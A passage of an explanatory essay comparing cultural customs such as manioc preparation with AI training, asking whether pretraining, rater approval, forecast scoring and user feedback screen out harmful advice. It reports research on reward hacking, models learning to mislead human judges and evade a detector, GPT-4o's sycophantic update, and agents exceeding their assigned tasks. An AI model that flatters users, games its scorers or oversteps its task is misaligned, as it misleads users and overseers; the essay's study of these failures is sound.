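| Unknown mechanism | A chemist or doctor | Laboratory work, sometimes over decades | Seldom, if everyone learned the custom the same way |
| Unknown purpose | A researcher who compares groups | Long fieldwork, and the knowledge may spoil the practice | It may bring a sincere but mistaken answer |
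| Forgotten origin | Whoever began it, or a historian | Little while witnesses live, a great deal later | Yes, if the right person is there to ask |
| Skill beyond words | The learner, by practising | Months or years | Less than watching does |
| Ritual | Perhaps nobody, as there may be no mechanism to find | None that would help | It brings out a meaning, or "this is what we do" |
| **AI systems** | | | |
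| Uninterpretable computation | Interpretability researchers, in part | Specialist work on each model | No |
| Undisclosed training | The company | Trade secrets and legal risk | Only if the company answers |
| Answer without reasons | The chatbot, or someone who knows the subject | Seconds to get a reason, longer to check it | Yes, if the user checks the reason |
| Unfaithful reasons | Researchers who run controlled tests | Many runs with planted causes | No, because the reply may be unfaithful too |

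### Invented reasons

Customs and AI outputs can both come with made-up reasons. Sylvia could easily have told a guest that cutting the ham lets the juices flow, and the Lille students who inherited a partial theory of the wheel explored fewer designs because of it. But people who follow a custom often say only that it is the custom. That answer is unsatisfying, but the learner can tell from it that the speaker has no explanation and that she should look for evidence elsewhere.

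A chatbot can nearly always produce an explanation, and a bad one can read as smoothly as a good one. Even doctors, who know far more about their subject than most chatbot users know about the subjects they ask about, can be misled by explanations. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, clinicians may put unwarranted confidence in models that emphasise explainability, and seem less able to catch major errors when using them.

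An unfaithful reason can still be true. If the chatbot tells the man that raw kidney beans contain a toxin which boiling destroys, he can look that up. For cooking dinner, it doesn't matter whether that explanation played any part in producing the recipe. It does matter if he wants to know whether something else shaped the answer. Suppose he mentions that he already plans to give up salt, and the chatbot approves and lists the benefits. The benefits may all be real, but the list wouldn't show him whether the chatbot picked them only because he seemed to want them.

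### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI hold it to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though how it works remains uncertain. Explanations that seemed good have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation.

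This is a strong argument, and some who want explanations concede much of it. *“Just” Accuracy?* calls London's reminder about the limits of medical knowledge very relevant, but holds that fairness demands explanations when AI helps allocate scarce care. A patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else can reasonably ask why, and telling her that the program is usually right does not answer her question.

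Other critics reject the comparison with drugs. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* points out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because complex devices fail in ways that users must know how to control. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents a rebuttal to London's argument, which is that test results carry over to new settings less reliably for software than for drugs. People often assume that a drug that worked in a trial will have a similar effect outside it, but a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city if the data there differ from the data its makers tested it on.

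A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care had saved them. The prediction was correct as long as hospitals kept doing this, but a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. The network was the better choice on accuracy alone, but the researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

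Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues on the patient's behalf that even a reliable diagnosis is poor care if the doctor can't explain it, because patients who understand a diagnosis are less likely to deny it, and patients who understand a treatment are more likely to put up with its side effects. He would allow opaque systems for patients in desperate situations, or as a kind of spellchecker whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. He takes lithium seriously as an objection to his view. But a doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient what is wrong with him, what happened to people like him in trials and what side effects to expect, though not how the drug acts on the brain. If an opaque program chose the diagnosis, she wouldn't know why it applies to this patient.

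*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, argues against London that preferring accurate black boxes to slightly less accurate systems that people can understand may itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use his phrase. The benefits of a medical system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. London would presumably want a trial to settle this, with doctors using both kinds of system, and he would be right. The replies limit his argument without refuting it. Opacity does little harm when people have tested something in its intended use and the conditions of the test still hold.

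Even then, a proven result can't provide everything. The University of Notre Dame counters Henrich with the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's complaint that a person who follows a tradition without knowing why has "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Its example is a boy who has a bar mitzvah without knowing that it confirms his Jewish identity and his commitment to the community. The ceremony has then lost its point, even if he performs it correctly. Mill's objection matters little for a recipe for beans, but much more for advice about whom to marry or what to believe.

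### Opacity as evidence

A learner's inability to explain a custom is evidence about its usefulness only if useful and useless customs differ in how often they are opaque. Suppose that 60 of 100 customs are useful, and that people cannot explain 80 per cent of the useful ones or 80 per cent of the useless ones. The unexplained customs then number 48 useful and 32 useless, so 60 per cent of them are useful, the same share as among all customs. Opacity would count against a custom if useless customs were more often opaque, and in its favour if useful ones were. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the manioc and ham examples suggest that opaque customs of both kinds are easy to find.

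Opacity does matter to one of the six conditions, that the learner has no better judge than the custom. A cook who doesn't know what a step does can't tell a safe shortcut from a dangerous one, so she has reason to distrust her own changes to the method. The African cook whose method raises the cyanide content has the same reason for distrust, and it keeps her from correcting the method.

For the man in the flat, the condition is weaker than it looks. Neither he nor the model's makers can see how it produced its instructions, but many people understand kidney beans. The packet may print the same instructions, and a food chemist could explain them. The Tukanoan cook had no such expert to ask.

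## Whether AI training selects by real-world outcomes

The Tukanoan cook can rely on a method she can't explain because households that prepared manioc badly became sicker and attracted fewer imitators. A company that trains a language model also tries many variants, in this case different answers, and makes the model more likely to give the kinds that score well. This filters answers by their real-world outcomes, as happened with the cooking methods, only if the score would drop when somebody followed an answer and came to harm.

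### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that came next, so the less likely the model rated that fragment, the larger the penalty. This measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, so if a writer made a mistake, the model scores best by predicting the mistake.

Preference training rewards a model for outputs that a rater approves of, and the rater usually decides within minutes. She doesn't cook the dish or take the medicine the model recommends, and she doesn't hear from anyone who did, even if she is careful and well informed and the company asks her to look facts up.

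*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that developers mostly train on tasks with definite right or wrong answers that a computer can check instantly. But the tests used for checking catch only the kinds of fault their writers thought of. In a newer method, still mostly confined to research, developers score a model's forecasts against what later happened.

| Process | What earns a good score | How soon | Who bears the cost of an error |
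|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | The health and standing of the households that follow it | Days to decades | The cook and her family |
| Pretraining | A high probability for the words a writer used | At once | Nobody during training, users later |
| Preference training | A rater's approval | Minutes | Users, since the rater loses little by approving a bad recipe |
| Training on checkable tasks | Passing a test, proof check or game | Seconds to hours | Users, if the check missed the fault |
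| Training on forecasts | A probability close to what happened | Weeks or months, or at once if the event is already past | Anyone who bets or plans on the forecast |

In each kind of AI training, someone has to decide beforehand what to score, but custom can select against a harm nobody has identified. In the Amazon, cyanide counted against a household's method even if nobody knew about it, because it still made the household ill.

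### Advice to skip a step

Suppose a user asks about bitter manioc, and one possible answer is to boil the root and skip the two days of standing. This shortcut harms Henrich's imagined family only years later.

Pretraining penalises the advice to rely on boiling alone only if writers contradict it. Suppose 100 passages in the training text deal with the question. In 90 of them the writer recommends boiling alone, perhaps with the sweet varieties in mind, and in 10 the writer describes the longer, safe method. If nothing in the context shows which kind of passage it is, the model gets the lowest average penalty, about 0.33, by giving boiling alone a probability of 90 per cent. Giving the safe method 90 per cent would raise the average penalty to about 2.08. In practice the context helps, because a toxicology paper starts differently from a food blog and the model learns to predict warnings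 in the paper. The answer a user gets may then depend on how she words her question.

In preference training, a rater might compare two answers about preparing manioc, one with a method that takes days and one with a method that takes half an hour. If she knows nothing about manioc, she may well prefer the quick method. If she looks it up and learns that the quick method leaves cyanide in the root, she will mark that answer down, and training will make it less likely. This correction depends on chemists and doctors having already traced the illness it can cause to manioc.

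Training on checkable tasks has the same limit, because no program can cook the root and wait 20 years to see the result. A company could write a food-safety quiz with the right answer in its key, but its writers would have to get that answer from the chemists.

A current chatbot will probably warn a user who asks about skipping steps in preparing cassava, since the danger is now well documented. A model built before anyone knew that the root released cyanide would have had less to learn from. Its raters would have had nothing to look up, and nobody would have put the question in a quiz. Only texts describing the long method of preparation would have trained the model against recommending the shortcut, and some of those might have called the long method a waste of time. In a village, the shortcut would still have slowly harmed the health of the people who used it, and this would have counted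 against it.

### Winning at Go

Games provide the best case that AI training selects by real-world outcomes. A Go player's goal is to win, and a program that trains by playing against itself is scored on whether it wins. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Ke Jie said of thousands of years of human tactics that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version that had defeated him 89–11 a few months later.

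Self-play can detect much smaller differences in how often moves win than human tradition can. Being fairly sure that one move wins 52 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent takes about 10,000 games with each. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found 118,348 usable games between people from 1600 to 2024, spread over a huge number of positions. AlphaGo Zero played about 40 times as many against itself in three days.

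Players also did not always choose openings by results. Beheim describes an eighth move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play. He may have been right, but the other players were following his prestige, not the move's record. So even in a game where every result is known, a custom can spread or disappear for other reasons.

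Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the jump in professional play that followed AlphaGo's win. They used the program KataGo to score more than 5.8 million human moves made between 1950 and 2021. For example, a move scored 97 out of 100 if KataGo gave it a 49 per cent chance of winning and its own choice 52 per cent. They also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence new to the record. Before superhuman programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

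Some of this could be memorisation, since about 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. But Shin and colleagues found a similar rise among the remaining 60 per cent, and also in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game is new and nobody could have memorised the best reply.

*Computers and chess masters* describes evidence against other explanations for the improvement, such as better coaching. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free program in early 2017, and the gain levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to the University at Albany's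 *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*.

Two points matter because small losses add up over the many moves in a game. Top programs now play far better than people. Beheim cites a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, on a scale where no human has passed 3,900. By the usual formula for such ratings, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Ke Jie's verdict on the tradition was too harsh, though. Beheim found that the mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, then settled. The main families of openings are still the ones players had established by the mid-20th century, and programs that had never seen a human game also converged on them. Beheim mostly compared the first two moves, which could hide changes later in the opening, but moves three to five showed a similar pattern, and a map of the first 50 moves showed no new clusters. Self-play was a rare independent test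 of a custom, and it corrected many details of the inherited openings but confirmed their broad shape.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a single move affects several fights at once. Tension was roughly level in professional games from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, because the rise started well before it, around the time of the first good Go programs. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates climb steadily through the late middlegame, while those of strong programs seem to stay low. A person who copies a program's way of keeping the board unsettled may not be able to cope with the positions that follow, because training tested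 those moves for a player that doesn't tire.

Go suits this kind of training because its rules are known exactly, so a computer can run a whole game and determine the result. No program does the same for a marriage, or for a family eating manioc for 20 years.

### Scoring forecasts against events

Since 2025, several groups have tried to train language models on the outcomes of real events. These events often come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model estimates the probability of an event, and the training routine compares the estimate with the outcome.

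The usual score is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 10 per cent gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 90 per cent gets 0.81. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast affects only the first part, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. So the model does best by giving the true probability, and sounding confident or pleasing a rater does not improve its score.

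*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a simple version of selection by real-world outcomes. A model wrote several lines of reasoning about each question, each ending in a forecast, and the researchers trained it to prefer the reasoning whose forecast was closer to the result. If the event did not happen, for example, reasoning that ended in a forecast of 5 per cent ranked above reasoning that ended in 10 per cent. Training on a single result can favour bad reasoning, since unlikely things do happen, but luck evens out over enough questions.

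In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report that they improved a model's Brier score by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The model then outperformed one about seven times its size. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions. They report that its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent and that it made 2.25 search attempts per question instead of 3.8. It also forecast better from evidence than the four leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, though companies have released stronger models since. Both teams evaluated their own systems, so independent tests would be useful.

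Training on forecasts of real events is much closer to a filtering history than training on a rater's approval is, but it tends to miss slow harms. Turtel and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues both had to hide information published after each question's date, because a model with access to the result doesn't have to forecast it. Pretraining text can also contain the result, so the useful questions are mostly those settled after that text ends. For a recent model, that period covers months, or perhaps a year or two, and chronic cyanide poisoning can take far longer to develop. A developer could train a model only on old text and test it on what happened decades later, but the model would have no information about the world since that text ended.

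Advice is also harder to score than a forecast. A developer can score a forecast about an election even if nobody acts on it. To score advice about manioc, some families have to follow it, others have to keep to the old method, and someone has to record how both groups fare for years. People also bet only on questions that have occurred to them, so nobody would have opened a market on whether boiling manioc was safe before anyone suspected the root was harmful.

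### Answers that satisfy the scorer

Training can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In a 2016 example, a program learning a boat game earned points by going in circles and hitting the same target repeatedly. Anyone watching could see the problem, but it is harder to notice when people give the scores and the answers become more convincing to them.

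Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect, using questions about long passages and programming problems, both with known correct answers. Thirty-five people judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for being right.

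The judges approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, depending on the task and the training score, but the answers were barely more accurate. The judges also became worse at spotting errors. On the reading questions, when the training score was based on the public's preferences between chatbots, they approved 70.2 per cent of wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent. For programs, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Some of the persuasive answers quoted invented statistics, and others argued more consistently for the wrong choice than the untrained model had. The wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that the students wrote. One passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while a program that the students rejected from the untrained model passed 58.3 per cent.

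The programming result also shows a risk of training on checkable tasks. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. When they trained on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often. So most of the problem came from using a score that a wrong answer could satisfy.

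This result may not apply widely, because the models were small and old, and a passage of about 5,000 tokens takes most people far longer than three minutes to read. A company that gives its raters more time, or tools for checking facts, may do better. But Wen and colleagues also showed that developers might not notice the problem. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code did no better than chance on their own model. Satisfying the scorer is still a problem, since AI companies reported several incidents in 2026 in which agents under test went far beyond the task their testers had set.

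The Yi diviners, whose rituals can become more convincing without curing anyone, are a closer parallel here than the manioc cooks. But a diviner's client lives with the illness, and his neighbours may notice if he dies, whereas a rater goes on to the next pair of answers without seeing the consequences of the last.

### Filtering inherited through text

A model might not need its own history of trial and error if it can inherit the results of an earlier one. A culture stores such results in its practices, and pretraining stores some of the same results in the model's weights. Much of what people have written about cooking, building or farming had already survived a lot of use before anyone wrote it down. Someone who follows the model's answer then benefits from that trial and error, just as the Tukanoan cook benefits from her ancestors'. In both cases, it is a decent reason to follow a practice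 that people tried many things and kept this one, even if nobody knows more than that.

This is a good argument, and it probably explains why the man's instructions for cooking beans are sound. Like the argument for custom, it holds only with a shared interest and a stable setting. But a practice spreads differently from a description of it.

Households lost imitators when a shortcut made them ill, whereas a web page stays up when its readers fall ill, and people copy it if they find it clear, surprising or convenient. As an invented example, suppose one household in ten uses the shortcut, and users of the full method gain imitators at a rate 20 per cent higher in each generation. After 12 generations, about one household in 80 still uses the shortcut. If one web page in ten recommends the shortcut, and people are 20 per cent more likely to copy it because it is quicker, about half of the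 pages recommend it after 12 rounds of copying. Copying text does not correct this trend unless a writer finds out about the harm.

Writers do sometimes learn how a practice turned out, and then text has an advantage over custom because it can record the methods that failed, often with an explanation. A cooking tradition passes on a method without that record. Medical texts, for example, described bromism, or bromide poisoning, long before the sodium bromide case. Yet when the patient's doctors consulted ChatGPT 3.5, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride without a specific warning. Those descriptions were very probably in its training text, but the question may have looked more like chemistry than cooking, and bromide is often a reasonable substitute in chemistry.

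Descriptions also lose detail. The Tukanoan procedure protects people through the combination of a particular root, particular tools and the right amount of grating, and a visitor who writes it up may leave out details that seemed too obvious to mention. A child who learns beside her mother picks up those details without either of them saying them aloud. A model trained on the visitor's account cannot recover them unless somebody else recorded them.

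How much of the filtering survives in text therefore depends a good deal on how fast the harm appears. Undercooked kidney beans make people ill within hours, so cooks soon identify the cause and writers pass on the warning. Slow harms get into writing only after someone has traced their cause, as doctors eventually did with pellagra. Text is thus a good record of the dangers a careful person could discover alone, but a much poorer record of the slow ones, which are where she most needs the custom.

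## Whether users' choices filter out bad AI advice

Unlike the raters who approve AI advice, users live with its results. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Some of them come to harm by following its advice. If their experience reached the company and changed what the next model tells people, use after release could weed out bad advice, as generations of cooks weeded out bad ways of preparing manioc.

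AI companies can train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They can also run A/B tests, in which they give a new version to a small group of users and compare their responses with those of people who still have the old one. They can count how many users come back. In a code editor, they can record whether a programmer keeps or deletes each suggested line, and train the next model on those choices. Customers can also leave for a competitor, which puts pressure on the company without directly changing the model.

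Most of these signals arrive soon after the answer. If the man with the beans clicks thumbs-up at all, he probably does so before he has cooked anything. He could cancel his subscription much later, but the company wouldn't know whether he left because of a recipe, the price or the slow replies.

Copying healthy neighbours was as imprecise a way to filter out bad customs as choosing between chatbots is to filter out bad AI advice. But there were many households, with small differences between them, and plenty of time. Only a handful of companies compete for most chatbot users, and their products differ in thousands of ways at once.

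### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them without good reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company's tests and user signals had shown.

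The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

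OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good before release. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the new version.

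OpenAI began releasing the updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides complimenting people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, users complained that it had become fawning. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

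Users' reactions helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. People in the A/B test liked the new version. The complaints came after many more people had used it for a few days, and by then the flattery was hard to miss. A milder increase in flattery might have stayed in place.

OpenAI drew two conflicting lessons. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of personalities. A few days later, it said it would hold back a release because of behaviour problems even when the A/B tests looked good. The second promise is the larger concession because it lets someone's judgement overrule what users appear to want.

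### What flattery does to the people who like it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On questions asking for personal advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

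In one of three experiments, 800 Americans spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that researchers had told either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Those who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more, and gave 13 per cent higher ratings of how likely they were to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering AI reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read a critical one.

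Users can reject flattery only if they recognise it. Many participants called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their rating of it but did not make it less persuasive.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, and people would understandably rather return to an adviser who takes their side than to one who scolds them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them, and choose which to keep talking to. The flattering one received 54.6 per cent of the choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

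A longer study assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that easy approval might do harm. The group with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and were readier to act on the advice. At the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though this measure was exploratory and they spent no less time with others. A company looking at its own records would have seen only the helpfulness ratings.

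People may also return to an AI partly out of habit. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts. The result is still a reason not to assume that every returning user is satisfied.

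Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence on the other side. Their 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give to a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a chatbot told to make them feel confident in their leaning, and some did not use a chatbot.

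The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who used it moved away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and errors on questions with a right answer shrank by 0.12. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions things the user hadn't thought of.

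The extra flattery cancelled most of this benefit, and users did not prefer it. They rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. Both differences are tiny, and the second could be chance. Worryingly, the more flattering chatbot seemed to reduce errors by less than the ordinary one, but it made people more certain of their answers.

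The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with answers stripped of all validation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with more. People seem to like a moderate amount. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, all of them favoured the user's side on average, and this tendency did not clearly rise after 2024. This suggests that companies have settled near the amount of flattery users prefer, which need not be the amount that leads to the best decisions. The topic matters too. An investment puzzle doesn't threaten anyone's self-respect, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when a decision does.

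### Two pieces of advice

Slow harms are harder to see than flattery, which is visible to anyone who looks for it. In a made-up example, two answers explain how to prepare the same food. Answer A pleases 60 per cent of the people who receive it and harms nobody. Answer B is quicker and pleases 70 per cent, but after some years it makes 5 per cent of them ill.

A company might show two answers, A and B, to 1,000 users each. If A gets 600 thumbs-up and B gets 700, the gap is far too large to be chance, so the company has good statistical evidence that users prefer B. Training on the ratings will then make answers like B more common.

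Measuring long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, would not reverse the result. Suppose the company asked the same people again ten years later, and all 50 who had fallen ill blamed the advice and withdrew their approval. B would still have 650 approvals to A's 600. To choose A, the company would have to record the illnesses themselves and count each one as outweighing more than two approvals, which would bring B's score below 600 (700 − 50 × 2). Almost anyone would give chronic poisoning a much higher weight, but the company can't apply that weight to illnesses it doesn't record.

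A thousand users per answer would be enough to detect the harm. Even if one person in ten would have developed the same illness anyway, there would be about 100 cases in the first group and 150 in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the company would have to assign the answers at random, know who followed them, and track everyone's health for years. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the model that gave the advice would have been replaced long before the results came in.

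A village would not necessarily do better, because customs also spread by appeal. If people copied whichever neighbours seemed pleased with their method, and avoided only those who had fallen ill, B would spread, because 66.5 per cent of its users would attract imitators (95 per cent of 70) and only 60 per cent of A's would. Tobacco spread across the world in much this way, centuries before researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer. A would spread only if people copied the healthy and ignored how pleased anyone was, and even then slowly, gaining about 5 per cent per generation. But illness does affect whom the villagers copy, whereas the company's records don't show it.

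### Failures that users notice

Users are good judges of AI advice when it fails quickly and obviously. A programmer who runs suggested code and gets an error deletes the code, so a record of which suggestions programmers keep is partly a record of what worked, although code that runs may still have an unnoticed security hole. Someone who gets sick after following an AI's advice and eating undercooked beans may well go back and complain. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

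Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also chose sensibly in some respects. They asked for help more often with complex problems and with problems that had a right answer. They chose to use the newer GPT-5.2 again about 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not find that extra flattery explained the difference. Competition for users probably improves models at many things, though not at avoiding slow harms like manioc poisoning.

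### Who loses when the advice is bad

When a custom kills its followers, fewer people are left to teach it to others. A mother who teaches her daughter a dangerous method risks her own child's health, but a company whose advice makes a customer ill loses at most that customer's subscription unless somebody traces the illness to the advice.

The company's interests overlap with its users'. Businesses won't keep paying for a model that gets things wrong, and lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators can cost far more than a few cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI withdrew a version that test users had liked, which a company interested only in short-term usage might not have done. But Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve flattery, because it is part of what brings users back. They want regulators to require tests for it before release. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that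 competition is not making flattery worse, but they don't show that competition is reducing it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue much more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions look after people partly because they need people to take part in them. Once machines do the work more competitively, an institution can grow without its people doing well, and the feedback that used to protect them breaks down. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. In culture, they worry that large amounts of AI-generated material will change which ideas spread, perhaps by exploiting human weaknesses.

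The same can happen to practical advice. A model can write a recipe that other models later learn from, whether or not the people who cook it stay healthy. This weakens the shared-interest condition even if every company means well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario treats technology as the driving force and society as merely giving way, even though people decide whether to use what technology makes possible. In his view, the scenario includes the feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow it down, such as public opposition and political conflict.

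The April 2025 episode slightly supports Jedlička's view, since users objected and the company reversed course within days, although the problem was visible on their screens. People can organise against flattery, job losses or a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not against a recipe that will make some of them ill in 15 years, unless someone has already worked out that the recipe is the cause.

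## Inherited practice and new combinations in AI answers

A Tukanoan girl learns to prepare manioc by working beside women who have done it for years, so the method she learns is close to the one that kept earlier families healthy, and the fidelity condition holds. A chatbot's answer may come just as directly from what people do, but the model may instead have combined pieces that nobody has used together.

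### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the man in the flat asks the chatbot four questions about his beans. The answers look alike, but past use supports some much more strongly than others.

| Kind of answer | His question | What he gets | What past use has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited practice | How do I cook dried kidney beans? | Soak overnight, change the water, boil hard for ten minutes, then simmer | The whole procedure |
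| Blend | How long should they soak? | Ten hours, from sources that range from four to sixteen | Other soaking times, perhaps not this one |
| Transferred practice | Can I make them in a slow cooker? | Instructions that work for beef stew | The method, with a different food |
| New combination | Can you plan my week's meals around my tablets and a low-salt diet? | A menu written for him | Each part separately |

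Blending sources does no harm in the case of the beans, and it can even help, because a middle figure is often closer to the truth than most of its sources if they err in different directions. With manioc, blending could be dangerous. Cooks can boil the sweet varieties straight away, while the Tukanoan method leaves the pulp of the bitter ones to stand for two days. An answer that averaged the two and recommended one day would match neither tradition.

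Applying a familiar method to a new case can cause harm quickly. Some slow cookers never get hot enough to destroy the toxin in kidney beans, so a method that works for beef can make someone ill if an AI recommends it for beans. People make the same mistake without AI. The Europeans who got pellagra were presumably cooking maize like the grains they already knew.

An AI answer has a history of filtering behind it only if it passes on an inherited practice that had one. The man usually can't tell which of the four kinds of answer he has, because a chatbot writes them all in the same fluent style and rarely marks which instructions are familiar and which it added.

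### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should stop thinking of language models as intelligent agents and compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what others have found out. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, so a shopper can respond to a higher coffee price without knowing why coffee has become scarce. A language model condenses a large body of text and loses some detail, like a compressed photograph. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

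On this view, the man with the beans is more like the Tukanoan cook than he seems, since both rely on what other people learned. But the compression loses detail unevenly. Farrell and colleagues point out that training makes a model match its text well on average, so it tends to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. It will therefore probably answer a question about kidney beans more accurately than one about a particular variety of bitter manioc.

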